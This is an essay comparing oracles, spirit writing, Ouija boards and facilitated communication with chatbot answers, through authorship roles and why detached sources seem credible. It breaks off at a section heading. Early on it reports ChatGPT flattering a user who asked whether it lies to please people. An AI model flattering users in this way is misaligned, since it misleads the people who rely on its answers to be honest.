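# Texts Credited to Non-Human Authors: How They Gain Authority, and What This Implies for AI Output

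## What it means to credit a text to a non-human author

People in many societies have given special weight to texts that they say no human composed. They credit such a text to a god, a spirit, a dead person or a procedure such as casting lots, although a human usually wrote it down. One well-documented example began on 24 October 1917, four days after the wedding of the Irish poet W. B. Yeats, when his wife George tried to let her hand write without consciously composing. The sentences were disjointed and almost illegible, but Yeats found them so exciting that he questioned the "unknown writer" day after day. He soon offered to spend the rest of his life piecing the fragments together. By his account, the answer was no: "we have come to give you metaphors for poetry." The sessions supplied the material for his book *A Vision*. Neil Mann reprints this account in *An Introduction to A Vision*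 and judges it broadly accurate.

According to *Metaphors for Poetry* (2012), a chapter on the poems connected with the book, the surviving script doesn't contain the famous line verbatim. George Yeats later told the biographer Richard Ellmann that she had faked the first attempt to distract her husband, who feared he had made a mistake in marrying her, and that an unknown force took over almost at once. The subtitle of the first edition, published in 1925, credited the writings of Giraldus and doctrines attributed to Kusta Ben Luka, sources Yeats had invented, instead of the spirits. He didn't disclose his wife's role or the spirits' until 1929.

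In *Ghostwriting in the machine*, an essay in the Australian quarterly Griffith Review, Tenille McDermott compares the Yeats sessions with AI text. McDermott asked ChatGPT whether it lies to please people, and it replied that this was a "tough but important question" and that raising it was helpful. Yeats and McDermott each asked a question and read a reply addressed to them that no person claimed to have written. McDermott concludes that both kinds of text repeat the questioner's own beliefs in amplified form. That fits Yeats fairly well, since he and his wife had both belonged to the same occult society, but it fits chatbots less well. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that developers have trained some commercial models to deny firmly that they are conscious. A user looking for a conscious companion would not want to read that.

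### Who utters, who composes, and whose position it is

The word "author" blurs these cases because it covers several roles, which the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) distinguished in *Forms of Talk*. The *animator* physically produces the words and is the "sounding box in use". The *author* selects the sentiments and the words that encode them. The *principal* is the person whose position the words establish and whom they commit. We usually assume that one person fills all three roles at once. Goffman's exceptions include reciting a memorized text, reading a deposition aloud and interpreting a speech as a politician delivers it. The politician may also be reading a speechwriter's words.

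Different people can hold these roles even within a single sentence of small talk. In *Interactive Footing*, Goodwin (2007) analyzed a recorded story in which a woman, Ann, tells friends that her husband Don, on a visit to a couple's new house, asked whether they had picked the wallpaper or been forced to accept it. Ann animates the remark. Don is its author and also its principal, since the listeners hold him responsible for the insult. But Ann laughs as she quotes him, which adds her own verdict without changing his words, and quotation marks could not separate the two.

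In Goffman's terms, a court clerk who reads a deposition aloud is only its animator. The witness composed the statement and stands behind it, so nobody praises or blames the clerk for the content. A *medium*, the person through whom a text supposedly arrives from another source, claims the same position as the clerk. But a court can usually find its witness, while the medium's spirit may not exist. If no spirit exists, the medium has filled all of Goffman's roles, perhaps without knowing it, and disowns two of them, composing the text and standing behind it. Yeats saw this possibility. In a draft that Mann quotes, he wrote that accepted psychology would make the system an elaboration by his wife's unconscious of ideas he had already published.

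With a chatbot, a different role is left open, that of the principal. A program puts the words on the screen, and a language model composed them, at least in the thin sense that nobody else chose that sequence of words. The witness is the principal for the clerk's text, and the medium names a spirit as principal, but often no one has adopted a chatbot's answer as their position.

A user can fill the gap by adopting the text. Larsen (2024), in *Når ChatGPT tager ordet* ("When ChatGPT takes the floor"), had three people draft an email with ChatGPT for an invented situation, then interviewed each for about fifty minutes. They described ChatGPT as a tool and themselves as the makers when they talked about the drafting, but hesitated when they considered sending the result. One had approved all of it but thought the words were probably not their own. Larsen therefore assigns the author's role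 to ChatGPT and leaves the user as principal and animator. Three interviews can't establish how common the feeling is, but they show people accepting commitment to sentences they didn't compose. The recipient may not know that ChatGPT was involved. Seberger, Datta Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative surrogates and the ethics of LLM-mediated communication*, observe that chatbots now draft, advise and explain without clearly signaling when someone has delegated the job.

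| Case | Who utters the words | Who composes them | Whose position they express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk reading a deposition | The clerk | The witness | The witness |
| Medium, on a believer's account | The medium | The spirit or god | The spirit or god |
| Medium, on a skeptic's account | The medium | The medium, knowingly or not | The medium, who disowns it |
| Chatbot answering a question | A program | The language model | Unsettled |
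| Email from a chatbot's draft | The user who sends it | The language model | The user |

The table also helps clarify a current dispute about AI authorship. *The question of AI authorship* (2026) reports that publishers agree they cannot credit a language model as an author. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) reports that some philosophers call the output "authorless works", while others propose co-authorship between user and system. Part of this disagreement is about the principal rather than the composer, because publishers want an author who can answer for the text, while Goffman's author only has to select the words. It is consistent to say that a model composed a paragraph and that nobody has yet taken responsibility for it.

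Goffman's author supplies both the sentiments and the wording, but ancient writers on prophecy had already separated the two. In Plutarch's *De Pythiae oraculis*, a dialogue roughly nineteen hundred years old about the priestess of Apollo at Delphi, the speakers discuss the complaint that the god of poetry seems to produce worse verse than Homer. A speaker named Theon answers that Apollo doesn't compose the verses. The god puts visions into the priestess's mind, while the voice, the diction and the metre "are the woman's". Theon adds that if she wrote her oracles down, nobody would take the handwriting for the god's or complain that royal scribes had better handwriting. Bad verse therefore reflects on the priestess, not on Apollo. Claims of non-human origin thus vary in strength, since a source that dictates a text is responsible for every word, while one that inspires it is responsible for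 much less.

Goodwin's main criticism of Goffman is that he analyzed the speaker in detail but treated the listener as a simple point on a grid. On the videotape, Don sits beside Ann, covers his mouth just before she quotes him, and then laughs in time with her, helping to produce the story without saying a word. Accounts of texts credited to non-human authors badly need the same correction. Yeats, as the audience, asked the questions in the published script and did the long work of organizing the replies into a book. A chatbot user writes the prompt. In both cases, the audience also accepts or refuses the claim about where the words came from.

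### Terms

The *attributed source* of a text is the being or process that a community says produced it, whether or not it did. A *channeled text* is one that its human writer or speaker says was dictated or transmitted by a non-human or dead source. *Automatic writing* is writing that the writer does not experience as consciously composing. The encyclopedia entry *Automatic Writing* says "it is the pencil that moves the writer", and describes a medium named Moses who kept writing consciously with his right hand while his left, as he understood it, wrote for his "communicators".

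Channeled texts and automatic writing overlap, but they are not the same. McDermott recounts that George Yeats began talking in her sleep on a train through California in 1919 and her husband wrote down her words, producing a channeled text without automatic writing on her part. In the same year, the French poets André Breton and Philippe Soupault used automatic methods to compose *Les Champs magnétiques* as a literary experiment. Several people can also share the medium's work. In Chinese spirit writing, or *fuji*, one or more participants guide a stylus over a tray of sand while attendants read the characters aloud and copy them down.

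*Divination* is a procedure that its practitioners say reveals hidden facts, such as casting lots or reading cracks in bone. The result may contain no words until somebody interprets it. An *oracle* is a person, procedure or system that people consult for answers they cannot readily check. (In computer science the word also means a hypothetical black box that answers a given class of questions in one step, and in AI safety it means a proposed design for an AI that only answers questions.) Whether a chatbot is an oracle in the everyday sense depends on who is asking and about what. For example, a programmer can run the code it produces but may have no quick way to check what it says about a rash.

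### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that generates continuations of text. Developers first train a neural network on a vast amount of mostly human writing to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it, as *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains. Companies often keep the training text secret, as *Bullshit Genres*, by the anthropologist Ilana Gershon (2023), points out. To write, the program computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. After this first round of training, the network will continue a sermon as readily as a shopping list, so developers train it further on judgments of its output. People and other models compare or grade answers, and a program can often check mathematics and code. The training then shifts the network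 toward answers that score well. When someone uses the finished product, the network continues a text that usually starts with the developer's instructions, which the user may never see, followed by the user's prompt and sometimes web pages that the system has looked up. Gershon notes that a line such as "You are a helpful assistant" calls up a persona, and Shanahan and colleagues describe the resulting behavior as role-play. People make choices at every stage, but no person chooses the specific sentence that the user reads.

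### Authority over belief and authority over conduct

An *epistemic authority* is a source whose word you give special weight on some subject because it is in a better position than you to know about it. *Deference* means adopting a source's answer because the source gave it. Both concern belief, whereas a judge's order has authority over conduct. The losing party must pay even if they think the judge is mistaken. People who consulted oracles often wanted both a fact about the future and an instruction about what to do.

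People can follow a text without being sure they believe it. The script plainly directed Yeats's work for years, but it is much harder to tell what he believed about it. In 1929 he wrote that some would ask whether he believed what was in his book, and that he would not know how to answer. In the 1937 edition he admitted that he had sometimes taken its historical periods literally, until his reason recovered, and said he now regarded them as "stylistic arrangements of experience". Similarly, a driver may follow a navigation app down a side street with no opinion about whether the route is faster.

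Webb Keane, an anthropologist of religion, makes both points about AI in the University of Michigan interview *Worshiping at the altar of AI*. He wants people to be careful about which decisions they let AI make for them and not to give it more credence than it deserves. His second warning depends on a further distinction between being authoritative and being treated as authoritative. A source is authoritative on a subject if it is better placed to know, and it is treated as authoritative if people defer to it. People can ignore a sound forecast or trust a worthless one. Researchers call it *overreliance* when users accept an AI system's wrong answer.

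Keane argues that people tend to project intentions and deep thoughts onto things that use language or other signals as we do, and he compares ChatGPT to Delphi and the Chinese divination manual *I Ching*. If he is right, this explains why people defer to such sources easily, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT is any more informative than a cast of coins. In a 2023 article for The Spectator Australia, Keane and the legal scholar Scott Shapiro add that AI, like divination, seems independent of its creators but is not.

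### What the attribution might add

Crediting a text to a non-human source may itself add authority, or the authority may come from other things that usually accompany the credit. The Yeats case can't settle which, because several of these were present at once. Odd whistlings and mysterious smells accompanied the communications, the messages suited what the couple already believed, and Yeats had just married the woman holding the pencil. A chatbot's answer also comes with other possible sources of authority, such as fluent prose, a well-known brand and a user's memory of earlier answers that turned out right. The attribution may add to these, perhaps because the person delivering the message visibly did not author it, which the anthropologist Pascal Boyer calls *ostensive detachment*.

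A clean test would keep the text fixed and change only the *source label*, the statement telling readers who or what wrote it. Yeats changed the label on *A Vision* between editions, from invented books to spirits, but he also rewrote the text. Theo Lutz, a German computer scientist, came closer with a prank. *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts* (Bajohr, 2024) describes how he generated a Christmas poem on a mainframe in 1960 and placed it in a youth magazine under the name "electronus", with no explanation. One reader complained about modern poets. Another didn't understand the poem but liked it, and had the impression "that there is something behind it". Only one recognized it as computer poetry. The next issue revealed that a computer had generated the poem.

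Bajohr infers from such reactions that readers of an unknown text assume by default that a human wrote it and wanted to say something. He names holy books as an older exception, since their readers credit the text to a divine will even where a human wrote it down. If this default holds, readers seldom recognize a non-human origin from the words alone, and somebody has to tell them. Lutz's readers had judged the poem before anyone told them where it came from.

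## Why a message seems more credible when no person chose it

Few readers of Lutz's Christmas poem could tell from the words that a computer had generated them, whereas a diviner's clients can watch the diviner throw pebbles, shuffle cards or open a slaughtered goat. Everyone present sees the answer come from something the diviner doesn't appear to control. Boyer (2020), in *Why divination?*, built his theory of ostensive detachment on such demonstrations. He uses them to explain why people find divination persuasive and why many small-scale societies insist on it before important collective decisions.

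### Motives in a village

In *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion*, Boyer describes the kind of problem he met during fieldwork in a Central African village. One man is exhausted all the time, and a married woman has had several miscarriages. Both have seen Western-style physicians, and everyone accepts that something in their bodies isn't working. The two still want to know why it happened to them, and why now. Since the villagers assume that some people can harm others by witchcraft, even unknowingly, the question soon becomes who did it.

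Suppose a man, B, is accused by a neighbor. Listeners will wonder what the neighbor gains, because such an accusation can ruin someone and the two families may be quarreling over a field. Mercier and Boyer (2021), in *Truth-making institutions*, connect this reaction to *epistemic vigilance*, the mental processes by which people evaluate what others tell them. If B's name comes from a pattern of pebbles instead, Boyer argues, listeners spontaneously treat it as less likely to reflect anyone's intentions or interests. They stop discounting for motive, which gives the verdict an advantage over anything said by villagers, whose family ties and grudges give them possible motives.

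The advantage in credibility is only relative. *On Algorithmic Divination*, a CASTAC post by three anthropologists, quotes Boyer on why clients in many societies travel a long way to consult a stranger. He sees no positive reason why a faraway diviner should be more reliable, only a reason to suspect the local one of bias.

Boyer also argues that an oracle's verdict helps people agree by serving as a *focal point*, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. A villager who openly backs the neighbor makes an enemy of B's family, and one who defends B offends the neighbor. Most villagers risk very little by accepting the oracle's verdict, since they can say that the pebbles decided, but B suffers for it. Mercier and Boyer add that individuals can exploit this, because someone who gets the village to consult an oracle may win support that they could not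 have won by asking.

People can accept a procedure as impartial without believing it is informative. Football captains accept a coin toss, for example, because deciding who kicks off requires only a public and impartial procedure. But villagers who are about to punish B for witchcraft presumably want to believe he did it. Hong and Henrich (2021) make a similar point in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* against theories that explain divination entirely by its social uses. They argue that a Greek general could steady his soldiers with a good omen only if they thought omens were informative.

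### A finger on a grid

The Ram Shalaka is an oracle based on the *Ramcharitmanas*, a sixteenth-century Hindu retelling of the *Ramayana*. Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari describe it in Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026). A person with a question places a finger on a random square in a 15-by-15 grid, and a fixed counting procedure leads to a verse that supposedly answers it. In the usual version, the user collects the letters in every ninth square. The 225 squares therefore hold only nine verses, and the starting square determines which one the user gets.

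People do everything here except match a verse to the question, which is left to chance. A poet composed the verses, somebody chose nine and arranged them in the grid, and the user works out what a line of scripture implies about, say, a job offer. But the poet wasn't thinking about the job offer, so no human meant the verse as an answer to it.

On the philosopher H. P. Grice's influential account, what a speaker means depends on what the speaker intends the listener to recognize. The linguist John Du Bois, in *Meaning without intention*, concluded from divination that meaning doesn't require such an intention. CASTAC borrows the term "apersonality" from this literature for the impression that nobody's personal judgment went into a result. It cites Du Bois for a list of things that let people utter statements they don't seem to author, from yarrow stalks and poisoned fowls to the chemical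 reactions in scientific experiments. A chemist who says that the test paper turned red is also claiming only to report a result. Good and useless methods can share this detachment, so people can't use it to tell them apart.

A believer may object that a god did intend the verse. Grice's account would then still hold, with the god as speaker, but not every practice assumes such a speaker. Boyer himself observes that divination works without hidden agents, as Hong (2025) notes in *Divination*, citing the *I Ching* as an example. Hong explains that many people have regarded the universe as a connected whole, in which any part can be a sign of any other. An ancient Babylonian manual for diviners justified reading signs in both the sky and the earth on the ground that the two are related.

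### Apollo and the two jugs

Unlike with dice, the audience of a possessed speaker sees a person talking and has to accept that somebody else is the source. At Delphi that person was the Pythia, the priestess of Apollo. Enquirers sacrificed an animal, walked through a sanctuary full of gold and silver offerings and put their question to her. According to Bowden's *Believing in Oracles* (2018), scholars now generally accept that she answered them directly and comprehensibly. People could therefore have interfered with the message, since the Pythia's own opinion might have shaped her answer and the envoys might have misreported it.

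In 352 BCE the Athenians consulted the oracle at Delphi through a procedure meant to keep anyone from knowing which option the oracle was choosing. They wanted to lease out land on the edge of the Sacred Orgas, a tract on the border with Megara that belonged to the goddesses Demeter and Kore, to pay for repairs to the goddesses' sanctuary. Bowden reconstructs the consultation from an inscribed decree. A secretary was to write the two options, leasing the land and leaving it untilled, on two identical sheets of tin. In front of the assembled citizens, an official would wrap each sheet in wool, shake both in a bronze jug, and draw them out one at a time, putting the first into a gold jug and the second into a silver one. Officials sealed the jugs, any Athenian could add a seal, and the treasurers took them up to the Acropolis. Three envoys then went to Delphi and asked only whether Athens should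 follow the gold jug or the silver. When they came home, the citizens would hear the chosen sheet read out. It directed them to leave the land untilled.

A modern researcher would call this a blinded design. Neither the Pythia nor the envoys knew which jug was which, so she couldn't favor the farmers or the goddesses. Bowden says that, seen from outside, it was an elaborate and expensive way of tossing a coin. Yet Androtion, an Athenian politician and historian of the time, wrote that the god had said it was better not to cultivate. Everyone at the assembly knew that an Athenian had drafted those words, along with their opposite, but Apollo got the credit because he had chosen between them.

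Hong describes a similar precaution among the Shona of Zimbabwe. When villagers suspected a woman of causing a death by witchcraft, the headman could collect a token from every woman in the village, such as a strip of cloth or a string of beads, and send them all to a diviner. The diviner returned only the token of the woman he found guilty, and she had to recognize it in front of the others.

The jugs are also a problem for Boyer's account, which holds that detachment is enough to give divination its advantage over other sources. A coin toss is as detached as anything can be, yet people today don't toss coins to learn what a goddess wants. Bowden's explanation is that the Athenians assumed that Apollo knew what the goddesses wished and could read the tin inside the sealed metal jugs. I think Bowden is right, though one decree can't show what individual citizens privately thought. The procedure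 ruled out human motives, but the Athenians had reason to expect a true answer because of what they believed about Apollo.

### What the verdict is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose you think there is a 0.2 probability that B is guilty. How far an accusation should change that probability depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the accusation if B is guilty divided by its probability if B is innocent. A rival who dislikes B would accuse him 90% of the time if he were guilty and 60% of the time if he were innocent, so the ratio is 1.5. The initial odds of guilt are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying them by the ratio gives new odds of 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375 / 1.375, or about 0.27.

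| Who or what names B | Chance if B is guilty | Chance if B is innocent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| An oracle, as its clients believe it works | 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 0.37 |
| A truly random device | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.20 |

If the oracle is a random device, its clients raise their probability that B is guilty from 0.2 to 0.37 when it should stay at 0.2. They would have done better to listen to the rival, because replacing him with a random device removes his bias but also any information he has. He lives next door to B and may have seen something, so his accusation is a little more likely if B is guilty.

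The village would do better with a neutral neighbor who saw what the rival saw. If she would accuse a guilty B just as often as the rival would, but an innocent B only 20% of the time, her ratio is 4.5 and the probability rises to 0.53. Boyer's listeners are right to worry about motive, because an accusation is much better evidence when it comes from someone with the rival's knowledge but not the rival's motive. But if the oracle is random, they are wrong to assume that its answer still reflects that knowledge.

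### Oaths and ordeals

An oath addresses the same suspicion in the opposite way, by tying the speaker more closely to the words. Mercier (2020) observes in *The Cultural Evolution of Oaths, Ordeals, and Lie Detectors* that people who commit firmly to a claim lose more trust if it turns out to be false. An oath signals maximum commitment in a form that others can easily remember and repeat. This only works for speakers with a reputation to lose, and many societies did not let foreigners, slaves or minors swear.

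Courts mostly turned to oaths when they had run out of other evidence. Nobody could then catch a liar, so an oath should have been no more credible than any other statement. Mercier explains its credibility by an intuition of *immanent justice*, the sense that bad deeds bring bad outcomes without any human arranging it. Among the Igbo of Nigeria, a man accused of adultery could clear himself by swearing to the ancestors, but if misfortune later struck him, people concluded that he had lied. An ordeal gave a result sooner. In eleventh-century Normandy, the accused carried a red-hot iron and proved his innocence if the burn didn't become infected. In both cases a physical event determines the verdict, so no witness or judge has to take responsibility for it. Mercier and Boyer therefore group ordeals and oaths with divination, as institutions that give a community an official version of what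 happened.

Mercier assumes that ordeals can't separate liars from truth-tellers, but the economist Peter Leeson argues in *Ordeals* that the medieval ones did. In his account, defendants believed that God would condemn the guilty, so only the innocent agreed to undergo the test. A priest therefore knew that a defendant who agreed was innocent, and rigged the iron or the water to clear him. Leeson offers this to explain why trials by fire and water, which should have condemned most people, exonerated most of them.

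If Leeson is right, medieval ordeals were informative because a priest chose the outcome while everyone credited it to God. The theory depends on defendants never noticing the priest's role. If agreeing to the ordeal reliably led to acquittal, a guilty man who had seen a few neighbors acquitted would have had good reason to agree too, and the priest could no longer have inferred innocence from a defendant's willingness.

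### Clients who doubt their diviners

Diviners' clients are often suspicious, which seems odd if detachment makes a verdict so credible. Hong and Henrich interviewed 76 Wa and Yi villagers in southwest China, and 96% of them thought that some diviners were better than others. All 16 who made a comparison likened consulting several diviners to consulting several doctors. When the researchers asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic work, the average answer was 64% of the time, and 9% of them said never. Characters in Athenian tragedy also regularly accuse seers of fraud, and Bowden cites Thucydides on the Athenians' rage at the seers who had encouraged the disastrous expedition to Sicily.

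Even so, people can defer to an oracle they trust only moderately over a neighbor they trust less. Suppose a villager applied that 64% to a yes-or-no verdict on B. (This is a stretch, because the question was about divination and magic in general.) The likelihood ratio would be about 1.8, and B's probability of guilt would rise from 0.2 to 0.31, still higher than the rival could raise it.

Much of the doubt is also about whether the detachment is genuine. Hong reports that the Gisu of Uganda prefer distant diviners, who won't have heard the local gossip. In one session, a diviner suggested to a Gisu schoolboy that the cause was ancestral powers, then ghosts, then witchcraft by a woman with one of several common names. The boy denied everything. He later admitted that he suspected witchcraft and that one of the names was possible, but he had wanted the diviner to tell *him*. The anthropologist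 David Zeitlyn, who studies spider divination among the Mambila of West Africa, told Stephan Feuchtwang in an interview that diviners who follow the procedure correctly can present the result as the mechanism's. If they get it wrong, other diviners may dismiss the result as their own opinion.

The 96% is harder to explain, because skill shouldn't matter much if a diviner merely reports what the pebbles show. But few diviners probably do only that. In *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination*, Hong and Henrich describe how diviners among the Nuosu, the largest branch of the Yi, rub an egg over the patient, drop the yolk into water and read the bubbles to find out which ghost is responsible. The diviners have general principles to follow, but they often rely on intuition, and many openly say so. The more a diviner interprets, the more skill matters and the more a motive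 can influence the reading, so hiring a talented stranger is a sensible compromise.

Besides checking the diviners, clients check the results, sometimes ingeniously. The Azande of Central Africa fed poison to a chicken and asked it to die if the suspect was guilty. Then they poisoned a second chicken and asked it to survive if the first verdict was true. As Hong points out, this detects poison that is too strong or too weak. But it can't detect poison that kills at random. If half of all chickens die whatever the question, the test will convict a quarter of the guilty and a quarter of the innocent. Its likelihood ratio is still 1, so a conviction is no evidence of guilt.

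The Yi have a weaker check. A client who doubts the egg reading can ask a second diviner to burn a sheep's shoulder blade and read from the cracks whether the proposed sacrifice will work. If the sign is bad, the client starts again and repeats the process until a good one appears, so some sacrifice is always approved eventually.

### Whether opacity adds authority

In their Fortune article, Keane and Tewari extend the comparison to AI. They argue that people credit a chatbot with authority partly because neither its users nor its designers can follow how it arrives at an answer. They see the same effect in oracles that use chance. Nobody can explain how the finger on the grid connects with the question, and the users don't care. Random outcomes make the answers seem impartial and their source mysterious.

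I think "disinterested" and "enigmatic" should be treated separately. An answer seems disinterested because the client can see that no person steered it, and enigmatic because the client can't see how the method could work. Answers from the Ram Shalaka seem both. The user can be fairly sure that no priest picked the verse, but may have no idea how a grid could give a meaningful answer about a job offer.

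A chatbot's user can't rule out that someone's interests shaped its answers, because the company's training choices and hidden instructions are as opaque as the system's calculations. CASTAC adds that companies sometimes keep their systems opaque on purpose to protect a competitive advantage, and that this also shields them from accountability. On Boyer's theory, a diviner who shuffled the cards behind a curtain should be less convincing than one who shuffled them in full view.

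People have long hidden their motives in this way. Hong recounts that in 7 BCE someone at the Chinese court fabricated a report that Mars had approached the star Antares, a terrible omen for a ruler, and the emperor forced his chancellor to kill himself to take responsibility. Modern calculations show that Mars was nowhere near Antares that year, so the omen came from a person who probably had a motive, not from the sky, which has none.

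Some evidence also suggests that people like to see how things work. Many of the villagers Hong and Henrich studied clearly preferred modern medicine to divination, partly because it cured them and partly because doctors with CT scanners could "see" what was wrong. Nuosu diviners try to signal that they are transparent. The philosopher Eric Schliesser recalls in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) that physicists kept using certain simulations that were inscrutable in practice. His example shows that opacity doesn't always put experts off, but not that it attracts them.

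Keane and Tewari argue from analogy and report no experiment. A direct test would give two groups of users the same answers, explain to one group how the system produced them, and compare how much each group trusts them. Their idea is most plausible for questions like whether to leave a marriage, where users can't check the answer and may be glad to hear from something beyond ordinary judgment. It is less plausible for routine work that users can check. In 2023, one CASTAC author watched a team of programmers use ChatGPT to help translate software between programming languages. The programmers treated it like a senior colleague they could consult on demand.

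## Automatic writing and the claim that the writer could not have composed it

*Recurso em Habeas Corpus nº 167478* (2025), a ruling by Brazil's Superior Court of Justice on whether a jury could see letters attributed to a dead man, quotes the 2017 police statement of Jair, the Brazilian who wrote them. In January 2010, Jair woke up in his living room feeling that somebody else was there. He sat down at the kitchen table and began to write in a notebook, in handwriting so bad that his mother asked whoever was writing to calm down and give a name. The name given was Conrado, that of a man shot dead four months earlier as he drove away from an amateur football match. The letter told Conrado's parents not to worry, and pages that Jair later wrote for them said the intended victim was someone called "Tibere". Jair told the police that the words had not come from his own impulse and that he hadn't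 known who Tibere was. He added that his family was Catholic and did not follow Spiritism, the Brazilian religious movement in which such letters are common.

Only Jair could tell whether the words felt like his own, whereas a whole village can watch pebbles fall. He claimed that he did not feel himself composing the letters, and also that they contained something he could not have known. An honest person can be right about the first claim and still be wrong about the second.

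### Movement without a sense of agency

Psychologists call the feeling of producing and controlling an action the *sense of agency*. On one influential theory, the brain predicts what a movement will look and feel like, then compares the prediction with what happens. A match gives the feeling "I did that", and a mismatch weakens it. On a rival theory, people work out afterwards who caused an action, using the situation and their existing beliefs. Both processes may operate at once.

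The movement needs no conscious decision. In 1852 the physiologist William Carpenter proposed what we now call the *ideomotor effect*, in which an idea or expectation produces small muscle movements that the person doesn't notice making. Ganos, Ferguson and colleagues (2025), in *Voluntary and involuntary motor behaviours in the varieties of religious experience*, give the example of a weight hanging from a thread. People who expect it to swing will set it swinging with their fingers, even when told to hold it still. These movements use the same nerve pathways as deliberate ones, and only the feeling of willing them is missing. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Wegner, Ganos and colleagues add that people lose this feeling more easily when a tiny movement has a large result, or when they can't monitor the movement as usual.

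Nobody else can check such a report directly, which makes automatic writing easy to fake. But Ganos and colleagues describe an experiment that largely avoids this problem. People judge a key press to have begun slightly earlier when they make it themselves than when something else moves their finger. Under hypnosis, participants who were told that their finger would move by itself pressed the key voluntarily, yet judged its timing as they would for a passive movement. A faker would have had to know about this small difference and imitate it.

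### Two people on one planchette

A Ouija board shows the alphabet, the digits and a few words such as "yes" and "goodbye". Two or more people rest their fingers on a small pointer, the *planchette*, and ask questions as it slides from letter to letter. Each player feels movements that the others helped to make, so players can easily misjudge how much they are moving the pointer themselves. It is also hard to see how the letters form words if nobody at the table knows which letter comes next.

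*Predictive minds in Ouija board sessions* (Andersen, Nielbo and colleagues, 2018) tracked the eye movements of 40 volunteers at a Ouija conference, most of them experienced users. Working in pairs, they used the board normally for about ten minutes and, for comparison, deliberately spelled BALTIMORE. The researchers counted a letter as predicted if a player looked at it before the planchette arrived. They analyzed 143 answers from normal use. Of these, 67 were meaningful, such as HENRY in reply to a request for a first name, and 76 were not, such as STACW in reply to a question about a place of death.

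Players were 37.9% less likely to predict each letter in normal use than when spelling on purpose. The gap shrank to 21.3% for meaningful answers. Prediction improved by roughly 5% with each further letter of a meaningful answer. Andersen and colleagues infer that the first letters are more or less random and that the players then unknowingly steer toward a word. For example, an English speaker expecting a name has few options after H, E and N.

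In meaningful answers, at least one member of a pair predicted the letters about as often as a single person did when spelling on purpose. Part of this match comes from counting two people instead of one, which doesn't require a joint mind. If each person independently looked ahead to half the letters, at least one of them would do so for three-quarters. The word spelled on purpose, BALTIMORE, was also an easy comparison because everybody knew it in advance.

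Eckhard Kruse, a computer scientist who takes the spirit hypothesis seriously, raises a more basic objection in *A Camera-Based Tracking System for Ouija Research* (2019). He points out that the eye constantly jumps around a scene, so a player who scanned the whole alphabet would "predict" every letter. His criticism weakens the claim that a glance shows who is steering. It doesn't easily explain why the same measure gave such different results in the two conditions, unless people scan the board differently when they are waiting for a spirit.

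In the questionnaires, people who believed the board could contact spirits tended to say that the planchette had moved on its own and that they had met some entity (the correlation between this belief and the feeling of contact was 0.64). Those who credited the players' subconscious minds tended to say that their partner had pushed it, and that they had too, but less. Both groups seem to have underrated their own part in moving it.

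### Showing the helper a different picture

The Ouija study measures who looks ahead, which only indirectly shows who composes. Research on *facilitated communication* gave much more direct evidence of authorship. In this technique, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person with autism or a severe disability while that person points to letters. The technique produced fluent sentences that astonished the clients' families. In an ordinary session, however, helper and client hear the same question and often know the same answer, so either could have written a correct reply.

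In the early 1990s, staff at the O.D. Heck Center in Schenectady, New York, set out to prove that the words were the clients' own. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website run by critics of the technique, describes their experiment. Nine helpers who firmly believed in the method worked with 12 clients, all of whom had agreed in typed replies to take part. A screen let the researchers show the helper and client the same picture, show them different pictures, or show a picture only to the client. In 180 trials, judges found no answer that clearly matched the client's picture. Some answers instead described the picture the helper had seen.

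A Finnish team later tested all 11 children who regularly used the technique at the two schools that had adopted it in one city. The children had practiced it for one to three years, and school staff considered six of them intellectually normal or even superior because of what they had typed. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) report in *Authorship in facilitated communication* that the answers matched what the helper knew almost perfectly.

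| What the helper knew | Expected if the child composes | Expected if the helper composes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same item as the child | Correct answers | Correct answers | 81 of 100 correct |
| Not the child's item | Correct answers | Wrong answers | 3 of 190 at least partly correct |
| A different word (reading test, included in the 190) | The child's word | The helper's word | Helper's word in 35 of 72, child's in 2 |

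The result in the first row would be the same whichever of the two people was writing, so years of everyday success had proved nothing about who was. The other rows can distinguish between them because the experimenters made sure the two people knew different things, then checked whose knowledge appeared in the text.

In one trial, children saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit while their helpers had read only the word "sleeps". The children's typed answers included "girl sleeps at home" and "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night", but none mentioned a rabbit. When the helpers closed their eyes and a researcher quietly turned the keyboard face down, two children turned it back over, while the others kept tapping on the blank surface. One girl who could type by herself correctly described a picture as "teddy eats honey", but typed nonsense for the same picture when a helper guided her hand.

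Defenders of the technique object that tests make clients anxious and that many clients struggle to find a specific word. Saloviita and colleagues tried to address this by using the children's own speech therapist, doing without screens and accepting approximate answers. The design also allows a stronger reply, because anxiety could explain why a child fails to type "rabbit" but not why the child's answer contains a word that only the helper has read.

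These results establish who wrote the messages only for the pairs and tasks that the researchers tested. Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues found no newer evidence that the disabled person writes the messages (*Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*). In currently popular variants, the helper holds a letter board instead of the disabled person's hand. A forthcoming review of 5,856 studies that mention these variants found none that adequately tested who the author was, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*.

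Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, thinks the review's criteria are too narrow. In his 2020 study, *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, he argues from the speed and timing of users' glances that they choose the letters themselves. Another study, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, finds traces of both the client's and the facilitator's styles in texts typed with physical support, though it can't determine which of them supplied a given sentence. These findings count against the view that the client is always passive, but they don't replace a test in which only the client knows the answer, and such a test would be inexpensive.

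According to The Transmitter, one popular podcast claims that people who use these methods are telepathic. Anyone who is certain that the client is the author could naturally make this mistake, because text that keeps revealing what the helper knows will look to them like mind reading.

### Too unschooled, too prolific, too well informed

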